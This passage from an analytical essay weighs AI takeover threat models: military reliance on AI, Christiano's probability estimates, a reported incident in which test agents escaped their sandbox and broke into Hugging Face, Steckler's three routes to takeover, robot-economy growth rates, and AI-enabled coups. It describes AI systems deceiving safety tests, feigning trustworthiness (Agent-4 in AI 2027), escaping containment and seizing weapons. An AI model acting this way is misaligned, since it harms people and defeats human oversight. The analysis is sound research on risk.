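Cooperation between enemy systems would be harder than this suggests. Each would have to discover that the other was also misaligned, reach an agreement across networks that both armies had built to keep each other out, and trust the other to honor the agreement. Similar training would help them discover each other's misalignment, because each could treat its own goals as evidence about the other's, but it would do less to help them trust each other.

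### What armed forces use AI for in 2026

Khursheed and Turner's *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over* (August 2026) collects evidence that militaries are adopting AI. Turner had recently left Google's AI laboratory because Google agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon, as he explains in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026).

That agreement is classified, but according to Fudan University's summary of a Reuters report, it lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". It says the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Turner says the deal contains no restrictions against killer robots. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a rule requiring "appropriate" supervision restricts the Pentagon very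 little if the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

So far, armies have used AI more for finding targets than for firing at them. The Nation (2026) traces the American programme to 2017, when the Pentagon wanted software to search drone footage for signs of insurgent hideouts, a job that was wearing out its drone pilots. This work later produced the Maven Smart System, which processes large amounts of intelligence. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says Maven has been used in Iran, Iraq, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen.

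Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* describes how much AI speeds up military work. Israeli analysts reportedly found about 50 targets a year before they used AI, and could find up to 100 in a single day with it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always decide what to shoot and when.

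The value of that decision depends on how much time the humans have to make it. On 28 February 2026, an American strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Common Dreams' *Apologies to Caligula*, an opinion column, relays a Bloomberg report that over-reliance on Maven was a major factor, together with outdated intelligence. Planners were racing to identify about 1,000 targets in the first hours of the war and had little time to recheck the list. According to Arab News, the United States had not disclosed whether AI played any part in the strike. If Bloomberg is right, an army can come to rely on AI for its judgement even while an officer formally approves each strike.

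This is still far from the dependence in Cotra's argument. An army that lost Maven would find targets more slowly, as it did before Maven, but it could still fight. The spending is also small relative to the US defence budget of more than $800 billion. Palantir, the main contractor for Maven, and Anduril, which makes AI-powered drones, had record defence revenues in 2025 of $903 million and $912 million, according to the Brennan Center. Together that is about 0.2% of the budget.

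### Christiano's definition and his probabilities

Paul Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, in which an AI learns from people's ratings of its answers. He later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, and he now runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, three public lectures in Toronto, speaking only for himself.

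Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as powerless as one ordinary person trying to stop the US military. An AI that caused a disaster, or crippled a government for a month, would not have taken over in this sense if soldiers could still defeat it. Christiano therefore has to claim, and does claim, that AI could overcome armies.

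His several probabilities are easy to confuse because they concern different events and rest on different assumptions. Some come from the lectures and others from an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Zvi Mowshowitz went through in his newsletter, thezvi.

| Event | Period | Assumption | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | not stated | developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | about a coin flip |
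| AI takeover | three years | none stated | "high risk", with no number |
| Loss of control | one year | none stated | nearer 10% than 1% |
| Loss of control | one year | full speed, with no precautions that slow developers much | significantly more than 10% |
| Superintelligence | one year | development does not slow down | about one in three |

Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, describes the last of these as the chance of a superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government". The one-in-three figure is therefore the chance of having an AI that could do this, not the chance that a government falls. If losing control within the year would require a superintelligence, his estimates in the last two rows, a risk well above 10% and a one-in-three chance of having a superintelligence, imply that a superintelligence would lead to lost control within the same year more than 30% of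 the time.

Christiano says that he has no quantitative model and no comparable past cases, and that any number is someone's subjective opinion. *We're all going to die?*, an essay by a political scientist, argues more generally that a percentage for an event that has never happened only expresses how confident somebody is, unlike lottery odds, which come from a known distribution. Christiano's numbers therefore add little to his argument, though they show how seriously a well-informed person takes it.

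He thinks AI systems would have four advantages over humanity: hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. Drones and robots matter most to the argument about dependence, because armies may choose to build them and connect them to AI. An AI could then use hacking to take control of machines that people had meant to keep from it.

Politics and persuasion could also affect the soldiers who remain. Gibbs quotes Christiano as saying that an AI could "recruit human allies" or play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government took drastic action against it, the AI could also create confusion about what was happening. Ordinary people might not know whether AI was causing the trouble, or whether the government or a technology company was abusing AI. Soldiers would face the same confusion, and Arendt's account suggests that an army that can't tell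 whose orders are genuine, or which side is lawful, might do nothing for long enough to lose.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People who study AI risk disagree sharply about what this means.

In his lectures, Christiano argues that the incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would. He says the two main things missing were a view of humans as obstacles to overcome and an ambition to take over completely.

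An essay in the Breakthrough Journal finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own will. Its two authors, who say they have no special expertise in AI, argue that the agents repeated tactics that their training had rewarded. OpenAI had given the agents impossible tasks in a poorly secured environment, with the safeguards from its commercial products switched off. The authors compare such tests to flights in which engineers push a prototype aircraft until something fails.

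These readings differ less on the facts than on what would happen with a more capable system. Volition may not matter much, because an AI that had only learned to take control of whatever stood between it and a high score could do great harm without wanting anything else. Mowshowitz thinks many people doubt a different step, that such an incident could grow until nobody could reverse it. He lists several ways it might stop, such as the AI getting its reward and losing interest in further control, or people noticing in time. The incident provides some evidence that AI agents will break rules on a large scale to reach a goal, but it happened entirely in software, so it provides no evidence about whether they could defeat an army.

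### Steckler's reply

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026), who once commanded a company in the US military, takes incidents like the Hugging Face one seriously but doubts that they foreshadow a rogue AI overthrowing governments by military force. He disputes stories like the one Cotra tells in a post on that incident, in which a swarm of agents gains control of an AI company and of the AI that the company develops next. Governments and militaries may by then depend fully on those systems, which would let the swarm seize hard power. Steckler cites Khursheed and Turner's post as a summary of such stories.

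Steckler says that AI could take over only if it wanted to, it was physically able to defeat or deter militaries, and people were careless enough to give it that ability. He then sets out three routes, which an AI might combine.

1. AI takes control of the existing arsenal. In the most common version, it takes over drones and other systems that the military built itself and handed to AI.
2. AI builds an arsenal of its own, using automated factories or people it has persuaded to work for it.
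3. AI convinces militaries not to fight. It might threaten, extort or cajole leaders into ordering their forces to stand down, and the forces would obey. Or it might control something so powerful, such as the American nuclear arsenal, that fighting back looked too risky.

The second route is part of the question of an economy run by robots. The third relies on coercion or persuasion, and it works only if a leader gives the order and soldiers obey it. Soldiers may be more willing to obey an order to do nothing than an order to attack their own country, so this route requires less of them than an ordinary coup does.

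Steckler grants that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but argues that the worst outcomes are improbable by default because so many unlikely things would have to happen together. He also argues that removing the physical obstacles would take a long time, during which the world would become more alert to the dangers of AI.

Steckler writes mostly about the first route. The US military has over 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, in about 80 countries and territories. It has millions of small arms, tens of thousands of military vehicles, thousands of combat aircraft, thousands of tanks and guns, and hundreds of warships. Most of this equipment is human-operated, physically secured and offline. Steckler was one of hundreds of company commanders, and he was responsible for about $400 million of equipment, including attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones. He says a swarm of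 AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

An AI could therefore seize the arsenal only after the military had replaced much of it with technology that doesn't exist yet. According to Steckler, pilots operate most of the drones now called AI-enabled, and the AI in them is software that does one job. Crews still have to switch on the small drones and load the larger ones onto catapults.

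He thinks that replacing the equipment would be slow, and cites an August 2026 study by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on the barriers to AI in the US military. He also notes that some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, until 2019. In 1986 the Air Force recommended replacing the A-10, an attack aircraft that had entered service in 1975, but it was still flying the plane decades later.

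Steckler also has practical reasons for making this argument. Poorly controlled military AI could do great damage even without a takeover, and he thinks many of the remedies for the two problems are the same. Officials who would dismiss a story about robot armies might take concerns about unreliable weapons seriously.

### How many forces an AI would need

An AI might need to control only a small part of the American military to take power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has between a few hundred and a thousand soldiers, so five would be at most about 0.25% of 2 million troops. If an AI needed only that share, most of the tanks and aircraft on Steckler's list would be irrelevant.

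In a coup, the rest of the army usually stays in its barracks because it expects the plotters to win and can accept them as commanders. Soldiers might be much less willing to accept rule by a machine. An AI that captured Washington with a few thousand drones would also still face forces on hundreds of bases abroad, with their own weapons and ammunition. The comparison with coups is stronger if the AI acts through a human leader whom the army already recognises, because the troops might then see the takeover as an ordinary political crisis.

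### How much equipment still needs people

Steckler is broadly right about today's drones. Scharre also described current drones as largely remote-controlled. In May 2025, a Ukrainian speedboat drone, the Magura V7, shot down two Russian fighter planes, and *Autonomous Systems Wage War* notes that human pilots controlled it.

However, there are more exceptions than his account suggests, and some are old. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships that can pick and hit incoming missiles once an operator turns on its automatic mode. Some missiles fly towards a suspected radar, switch on a seeker and destroy what they find, with no human control after launch. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) mentions an Estonian ground robot with autonomous navigation that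 has been used in combat in Ukraine.

ZNetwork's *Escape Velocity* cites evidence from The New York Times that a self-directed Russian drone with an onboard Nvidia chip killed three Ukrainians on 6 July 2026. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto soldiers' faces and fires. It also says the US military announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in April.

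These cases are hard to add up. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that nobody can agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon, because weapons range from full human control to killing with no human input. A total would also include weapons that don't matter for takeover, such as the Phalanx, which is highly autonomous but is built only to hit missiles and has no way to take part in a rebellion. Takeover by this route requires weapons that a general-purpose AI can direct and that keep working when their crews refuse to help. That rules out a drone that can choose its own target but needs people to put it on a catapult.

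Offline equipment also depends on networks indirectly, because its crews need fuel, spare parts, orders and information about targets, and much of this is sent or coordinated over networks. If the reports about Minab are accurate, weapons that nobody had hijacked hit a school because planners trusted a faulty target list. An AI that controlled such lists could misdirect an army without controlling its weapons. It would probably lose that influence once officers noticed the pattern, so this method would work better for disrupting an army than for commanding one.

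### Whether armies would stay slow

Like Steckler, former Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig thinks the Pentagon changes slowly. In ChinaTalk's July 2025 interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he says that the department already knows AI matters but struggles to act on it. According to the interviewers' summary, he thinks its rigid, separate branches chronically neglect fields such as cyber and AI.

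But Danzig thinks AI could bring changes on the scale of the move from feudalism to capitalism in perhaps less than a decade. He also stresses the large but temporary advantage of being first to use AI to secure one's own software and break into an opponent's. His view therefore supports both Steckler's account of how armies behave now and Cotra's account of the pressure on them to change.

Steckler's examples mostly come from peacetime and mostly concern hardware. Software spreads faster. Maven, for example, went from sorting video to supporting several wars in under a decade. War can speed up hardware too. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that in April 2025 Vladimir Putin said Russia had produced 1.5 million drones in the past year. Most needed human pilots, but production on that scale shows that a large military can adopt a new kind of weapon within a few years when it is fighting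 for something it badly wants.

An army that was slow to become dependent on AI might be just as slow to end its dependence after people had learned that the AI was dangerous. The floppy disks are an example, since the same slowness to adopt new technology kept the old technology in use for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for overseeing an AI system are largely fixed once a military has fielded it. It recommends that Congress require proof of reliability and oversight before the Pentagon awards a contract.

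The argument from slowness is strongest against short timelines. Christiano sees a serious risk within a year, but no military could replace most of its crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles in that time. If AI took over that soon, it would have to rely mainly on hacking, persuasion or new weapons. A takeover through military dependence on AI would probably happen later, when people had had more time to notice the danger. Someone who believes in both a takeover next year and a takeover through dependence needs a separate argument for each.

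### Whether unlikely steps multiply

Steckler's claim that the obstacles compound is partly a claim about arithmetic. If a takeover needs five steps, each has a 50% chance, and none affects the others, then the chance that all five happen is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, makes a similar argument against *AI 2027*. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he says that each new passage of the scenario describes something less likely to happen by its stated date than the one before.

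The calculation changes a great deal if the steps depend on each other. Suppose the first step still has a 50% chance, but success there raises each of the other four to 90%. The total is then

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 33%.

This could happen if the first step were a misaligned AI that was very good at deceiving people, because the same ability would help it pass safety tests, win the army's trust, hide its preparations and mislead commanders during the attack. But dependence between the steps can also lower the total probability. If early success alarmed people and reduced the chance of each later step to 30%, the total would fall to about 0.4%.

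Takeover is more likely if there are several routes to it. Three independent routes with a 3% chance each give about a 9% chance that at least one works. Steckler's three routes aren't fully independent, though, because all of them require an AI that wants to take over, so their combined chance can't exceed the chance that such an AI exists. Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that classic arguments assume many easy paths. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps along one path is a good reply to someone whose story depends on that particular path, but not to these arguments.

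The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. Anyone can split an event into ten steps, give each a 50% chance, and conclude that the event has about a one-in-a-thousand chance. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each is an estimate of how likely that step is once all the earlier ones have happened.

Armies handing over enough weapons to AI is the step least likely to follow automatically from the others, because it depends on budgets, factories, laws and wars as well as on how clever the AI is. In the earlier case, where the first step has a 50% chance and the rest rise to 90%, the total is about 18% if the handover is instead given a 50% chance, and under 2% if it is given a 5% chance. Much of the disagreement between Steckler and his opponents is therefore about how likely the handover is.

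Cotra and Christiano would strengthen their case about the handover by specifying which weapons a general-purpose AI would direct, how many of them could fight without crews, and why the remaining forces would lose or stand aside. They also need to explain why an army that anticipated the danger couldn't go back to its older equipment. Evidence that units had stopped training to fight without AI would support their case, as would evidence that one developer's model was running targeting, supply and communications at once.

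Steckler needs to show that the obstacles he identifies would remain under the conditions his opponents describe, because peacetime procurement is a poor guide to what a government would do if it believed a rival's AI was about to make its army useless. He also needs to show that an AI couldn't win with the small share of forces that has been enough for some coups, and that crewed units could keep fighting after the AI that supplied their orders and information turned against them.

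## An economy of robots that needs no people

Steckler described several routes to takeover, including one in which an AI builds its own arsenal in automated factories. Such factories would matter even to an AI with no plans to fight. Until machines can power and repair its hardware, the AI depends on people for that work, and it would endanger itself by killing them or driving them to stop.

An AI's dependence on human labour gives people less leverage than it seems to. If the staff of a power station walked out, they would also cut off power to hospitals and their own homes. One technician's refusal achieves little unless others join in, and each may wait for the rest, as subjects do in Hume's account of tyranny. A large enough refusal would still stop the AI, unless it didn't need human labour.

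In her interview with Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra counts AI as self-sufficient only if AI systems could keep increasing their numbers after a plague killed every human. She thinks AI will more likely than not pass this test within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

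### RAND's study of extinction

Cotra thinks AI would have to be self-sufficient to drive humanity extinct. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on national security, reached a similar conclusion in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

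His team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they counted only the death of every human being as extinction.

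The team examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate climate change. They concluded that a nuclear war would most likely leave survivors who could rebuild the population. They judged an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but it would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but much stronger greenhouse gases could if an AI evaded international monitoring and had them produced on an industrial scale. The team found that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident.

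Vermeer lists four things the AI would need to do:

1. adopt extinction as an objective
2. gain control of the physical systems that create the threat
3. persuade people to help, and hide its actions for long enough to succeed
4. carry on without people to support it.

The team concluded that the AI's attempt would fail unless it had all four abilities. It would need the last because some people would survive society's collapse, and it would have to keep acting against them after the people who maintained its machines had died or fled. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to. According to The Sociable, a news site, the report also found that AI could cause considerable devastation short of extinction if it had enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

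The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, replies that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Netherlands' population of nine million, and the country surrendered. An AI that had gained control in this way could take as long as it liked to do whatever it wanted next.

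This is a good argument against treating extinction as the only danger. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise separate extinction from the permanent loss of human influence, and point out that evidence for one step towards disaster doesn't support the whole path. But the Germans coerced the Dutch into surrendering with an army already in the country and aircraft that could bomb another city. After the surrender, Dutch workers kept the country running. An AI that conquered people like this wouldn't need to be self-sufficient, but it would need some equivalent of the German army, and it would still depend on the conquered people's labour.

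### Three stages of growth

To do without people, an AI would need robots that can do all the physical work people do now, including making more robots. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that AI that could do human work at a competitive cost would lead to such robots, because an AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Forethought researchers Davidson and Hadshar (2025) try to estimate what would happen next. An industrial explosion is their term for a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect it to begin after AI has started to speed up AI research, and to go more slowly at first. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but it would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even after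 perfecting the design. Robots also improve more slowly than software. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, and AI algorithms every year or less.

The process starts with AI directing human workers. The workers might wear cameras and microphones so the AI could watch them work, advise each of them in real time and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold before anyone built better robots. In their estimate, more productive workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and people moving into manual work after AI takes their office jobs would double it again.

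The tripling comes from the gap between the best firms and the average one. Part of that gap is due to better equipment, which advice through an earpiece can't supply, and Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by using a smaller gap. A doubled workforce would also need tools and materials. But a reader of the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* passed on an objection from David Manheim that the estimate could be far too low. The estimate assumes that workers' ability follows a normal distribution. If the best workers are many times better than average, bringing everyone up to their level would gain more. That larger gain depends on whether an AI can teach what makes the best workers so good.

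Human effort eventually reaches its limits, and robots take over more of the work until they are better than the best manual workers at every task. Factories would make parts for the machines that make parts for other machines, so the whole network could reproduce itself, though no single robot would. AI could stop needing people at this stage. In the last stage, the machines get smaller, because small things are quicker to build, until the process ends in nanotechnology.

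### How long the first doubling would take

Davidson and Hadshar measure the speed of the robot stage by how long the number of robots takes to double. The most recent doubling took six years. They estimate in two ways how quickly the number could double with today's machinery and unlimited AI labour to run it.

In 2022, American manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar's worth of physical capital, such as buildings and machines. If all of that value had been new physical capital, the stock would have doubled in about two years. This estimate ignores the cost of human labour, but Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would more than make up for it. They also think very capable AI managers might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

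This figure covers only manufacturing, and an economy that reproduces itself also has to double its mines, power stations and ports. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, the physicist Damon Binder makes a broader estimate of how fast a self-replicating economy could grow if labour were free. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and also finds that the economy would double roughly every year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

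In their other estimate, Davidson and Hadshar calculate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, would do about $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen the estimate to one or two years because building new factories costs more than renting old ones, and building them quickly costs even more. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the human office work that goes into making a robot.

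They give this second method less weight. Another weakness is that a labourer's wage reflects what one more worker is worth while workers are scarce, and the hundred-millionth robot might be worth much less.

They conclude in the main text that the first doubling might take on the order of a year, but the appendix with the calculations ends with a figure of "a few years".

### From 100,000 robots to a billion

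If there are N0 robots at the start and their number doubles every T years, the number after t years is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T).

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots have been made so far. Growing from 100,000 to one billion would be a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13.3 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time from 100,000 to one billion |
|---|---|
| 6 years (the most recent doubling of all robots) | 80 years |
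| 2 years | 27 years |
| 1 year | 13 years |
| 3 months | 3.3 years |

The doubling time would probably shorten, because factories usually make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the first doublings take a year each and the growth rate doubles after every three, the billionth robot arrives after about 5.7 years, rather than the 13 it would take at a constant doubling time. Across their whole range, it arrives after two to eight years.

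Most of the 5.7 years pass while there are still few robots. It takes three years to reach 800,000 and another year and a half to reach 6.4 million, but only a little over a year more to reach a billion. People who wanted to stop the build-up would have several years when the robots were too few to put up much resistance, but less than six months left once there were 50 million.

The formula also doesn't account for robots wearing out. Lee contrasts a prototype that runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days with a human body that can work for decades. Without wear, a robot population that doubles every year grows at a continuous rate of ln 2, or about 69% a year. If robots last L years on average, wear reduces that rate by 1/L, so the population grows only if L is more than about 17 months. If robots last five years on average, the population takes about 1.4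 years to double instead of one.

Davidson and Hadshar think robots might eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. A reader asked why evolution would have found the fastest possible rate, and suggested that well-designed machines might beat it. Energy would eventually limit the number of robots. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion humanoid robots if they were as efficient as human bodies. When they extend their most aggressive assumption to that number, they get a doubling time of less than a second, so the learning curves can't hold up to that point.

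### The robots in *AI 2027* and the robots in factories

The scenario *AI 2027* describes such a build-up. Its misaligned AI, Agent-4, doesn't try to escape from its data centre, because its developer will keep giving it more responsibility as long as it seems trustworthy. It designs a successor whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4, which includes accumulating power and resources.

In the ending where the developer keeps using Agent-4, the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace that really serves the AIs. A robot economy grows until it dominates the world, and people realise that it needs them less and less. By 2030 it is expanding into areas where people live, and the AI kills almost everyone. The robots then spread through the solar system.

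The AI doesn't attack the people who maintain its machines until robots can replace them. Waiting lets it meet RAND's requirement that it carry on without people, and avoid a fight during the years when people could have won.

But the story reaches this point only about two and a half years after the developer decides to keep using Agent-4 in late 2027. If dominating the world took a billion robots and the build-up started from 100,000, the number would have to double about every ten weeks, which is about five times as fast as the yearly doubling that Davidson and Hadshar suggest for the start. The number could grow more slowly if an AI started from a larger base, for example by converting car factories.

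Robot production today is tiny by comparison. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that in 2025, the latest full year with figures, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms, the main kind of industrial robot. Humanoid production had been doubling every six months and robotic arm production about every eight years. If both trends continued, manufacturers would make about 64,000 humanoids and 620,000 arms in 2026. Denain and Rivière warn that the humanoid trend is probably anomalous, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

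They also consider what would happen if demand for robots suddenly soared at the end of 2027, around when the *AI 2027* build-up begins. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Anything above 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Even at 15 million a year, making a billion would take more than sixty years.

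Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. Their numbers therefore show how much the timetable in *AI 2027* depends on superintelligence being far better than people at running factories, but they don't refute the scenario.

### What could slow the robots down

The scarcest parts are currently high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid robot typically needs 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. They think production could grow ten to thirty times by 2030 if demand soared, because making reducers doesn't require the extreme precision or clean rooms that making chips does.

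Factories also take time to build. A new one takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an American car plant can take as little as six months. During the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, with a great deal of government money.

Energy and bulk materials may limit the robots themselves less than people expect. A billion robots using 100 watts each, about as much as a human body, would need 100 gigawatts, or roughly 3% of the electricity the world generates. If they used ten times as much, they would need about 30%. The mines, smelters and data centres supporting them would need far more, and a new mine often takes over a decade to open.

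Davidson and Hadshar guess that resources won't hold growth back, though they call this an important question for further research. They argue that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have found substitutes, used less or improved their mining. But those economies took decades to double. A substitute that takes ten years to develop would come too late for an economy that doubles every year.

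In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that change will be slow, because people and organisations take decades to absorb a powerful technology, however quickly it improves. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI can learn much of what it needs to know only by acting in the real world, where feedback is slow and mistakes have serious consequences.

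Some people who expect very fast progress accept part of this. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, but he expects less acceleration in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Even in *AI 2027*, a shortage of computing power for experiments holds back the AI researchers. Robot engineering would face similar delays, because engineers need time to find out whether a joint will last for years, even if they test it day and night.

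Lee also points to tacit knowledge, meaning skills that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial incentive to train AI to do those jobs. She adds that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

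They also disagree about why today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Lee thinks the robots' bodies still fall well short, especially the hands, which can't match human touch and fine control. Cotra, like Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks the software is probably the bigger problem. In a paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of widely used robots might be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. An AI that could send such an update wouldn't have to build its first robots itself, though it would still need a way to repair and replace them.

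### Using people until the robots are ready

One reply to the argument from bottlenecks is that an AI could direct human workers first. Denain and Rivière's figures suggest it might not need many to make the robots. They estimate that factories able to make ten million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run. Most of the jobs wouldn't require advanced skills. These figures leave out the miners, power workers and parts suppliers the factories would depend on.

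Lee accepts part of this reply. He thinks AI could in theory run a whole society of willing people, using cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them at a reasonable cost. Cotra suggests this might take only thousands of people working alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take more like tens of millions of people, because so much of the work is spread across many places. If a machine can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the other 1%.

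The reply deals well with clumsy robots and missing knowledge, because people already have good hands and can show an AI what the textbooks leave out. It helps less with construction times, and it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because companies and governments would still have to reorganise around the AI. Lee also doubts that people would accept an AI telling them exactly what to do. They might if the pay was good, and many warehouse workers and delivery drivers already take much of their direction from software.

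This partly supports the coercion objection and partly weakens it. While an AI still relies on human workers, they could stop it by refusing to work. But they may see no reason to refuse, since they would be doing legal, paid work for a company whose robots could help end hunger and disease. The police and courts would protect the factories like any other property, so the AI wouldn't need enforcers of its own during this period. It would, however, need people to keep trusting it for several years while it openly built enormous factories.

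### Outgrowing other countries

A country could also use this kind of growth to overtake its rivals without attacking them. Davidson and Hadshar think if the industrial explosion is fast, a country leading in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether one country could outgrow all the others combined.

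If a country started with a quarter of the world's output and doubled its own every year while everyone else grew by 3% a year, it would produce more than the rest of the world combined after about 1.7 years, and ten times as much after about five. If it started with only 5% of the world's output, it would catch up after about four and a half years.

The leader could do this without taking anything from anyone. In Bales's terms, it would gain power-to. It would gain power over other countries only if it used its factories to build weapons they couldn't match or made them depend on its goods.

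The result depends heavily on whether other countries can copy the leader. If two countries start out equal and both double their output every year, a one-year head start makes the leader twice as large as the other. If they double every three months, the same head start makes it sixteen times as large. Binder argues that competition makes it hard for countries to hold back, since one that chose slow growth would fall behind.

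Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage, so that one could lose the race to build general AI but still come to dominate industry. China builds factories faster than the West does, which gives this idea some support.

Rivals could also use force before they fell too far behind. A government that expected its neighbour to become ten times as strong within five years would have good reason to act while its army still mattered. It could bomb the new factories, blockade them, or threaten to do so unless the leader slowed down or shared the technology. The leader might therefore have to fight a war even if it did not start one.

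Nuclear weapons make the outcome even less certain. They can deter a much richer enemy as long as that enemy can't destroy them or shoot them down, but only from taking things their owner would fight for, which might not include the seabed or the asteroids.

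## Seizing a state with machines in place of soldiers

An army of machines that needed few people would also help someone seize power in their own country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group, or even one person, could do it. They agree with the coercion objection that force matters, and with Hume that force has always needed obedient people. They worry that AI could remove that need, letting whoever commanded the machines rule without anyone else's support.

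The AI in this theory does what its commander tells it and needs no goals of its own. So teaching AI to do what its controllers intend wouldn't prevent this kind of takeover. It might even help the plotters, who would have less reason to fear their own machines.

### What rulers have needed people for

Dean Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that rulers have depended on workers as well as obedient soldiers, because workers' taxes pay for the army and the officials. (Ball leads a team at OpenAI but writes here only for himself.) If AI replaced most of the officials too, the state might fund itself from the output of data centres instead of wages. Ball fears that this would leave ordinary people with little or nothing to bargain with.

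The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes a similar argument about elites. Throughout history, the owners of capital have needed other people's skills and labour, and a country's military power has depended partly on the size of its population. If AI and robots ended that, elites would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility, not as a forecast. (In Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, citizens lose their bargaining power without anyone plotting to take it.)

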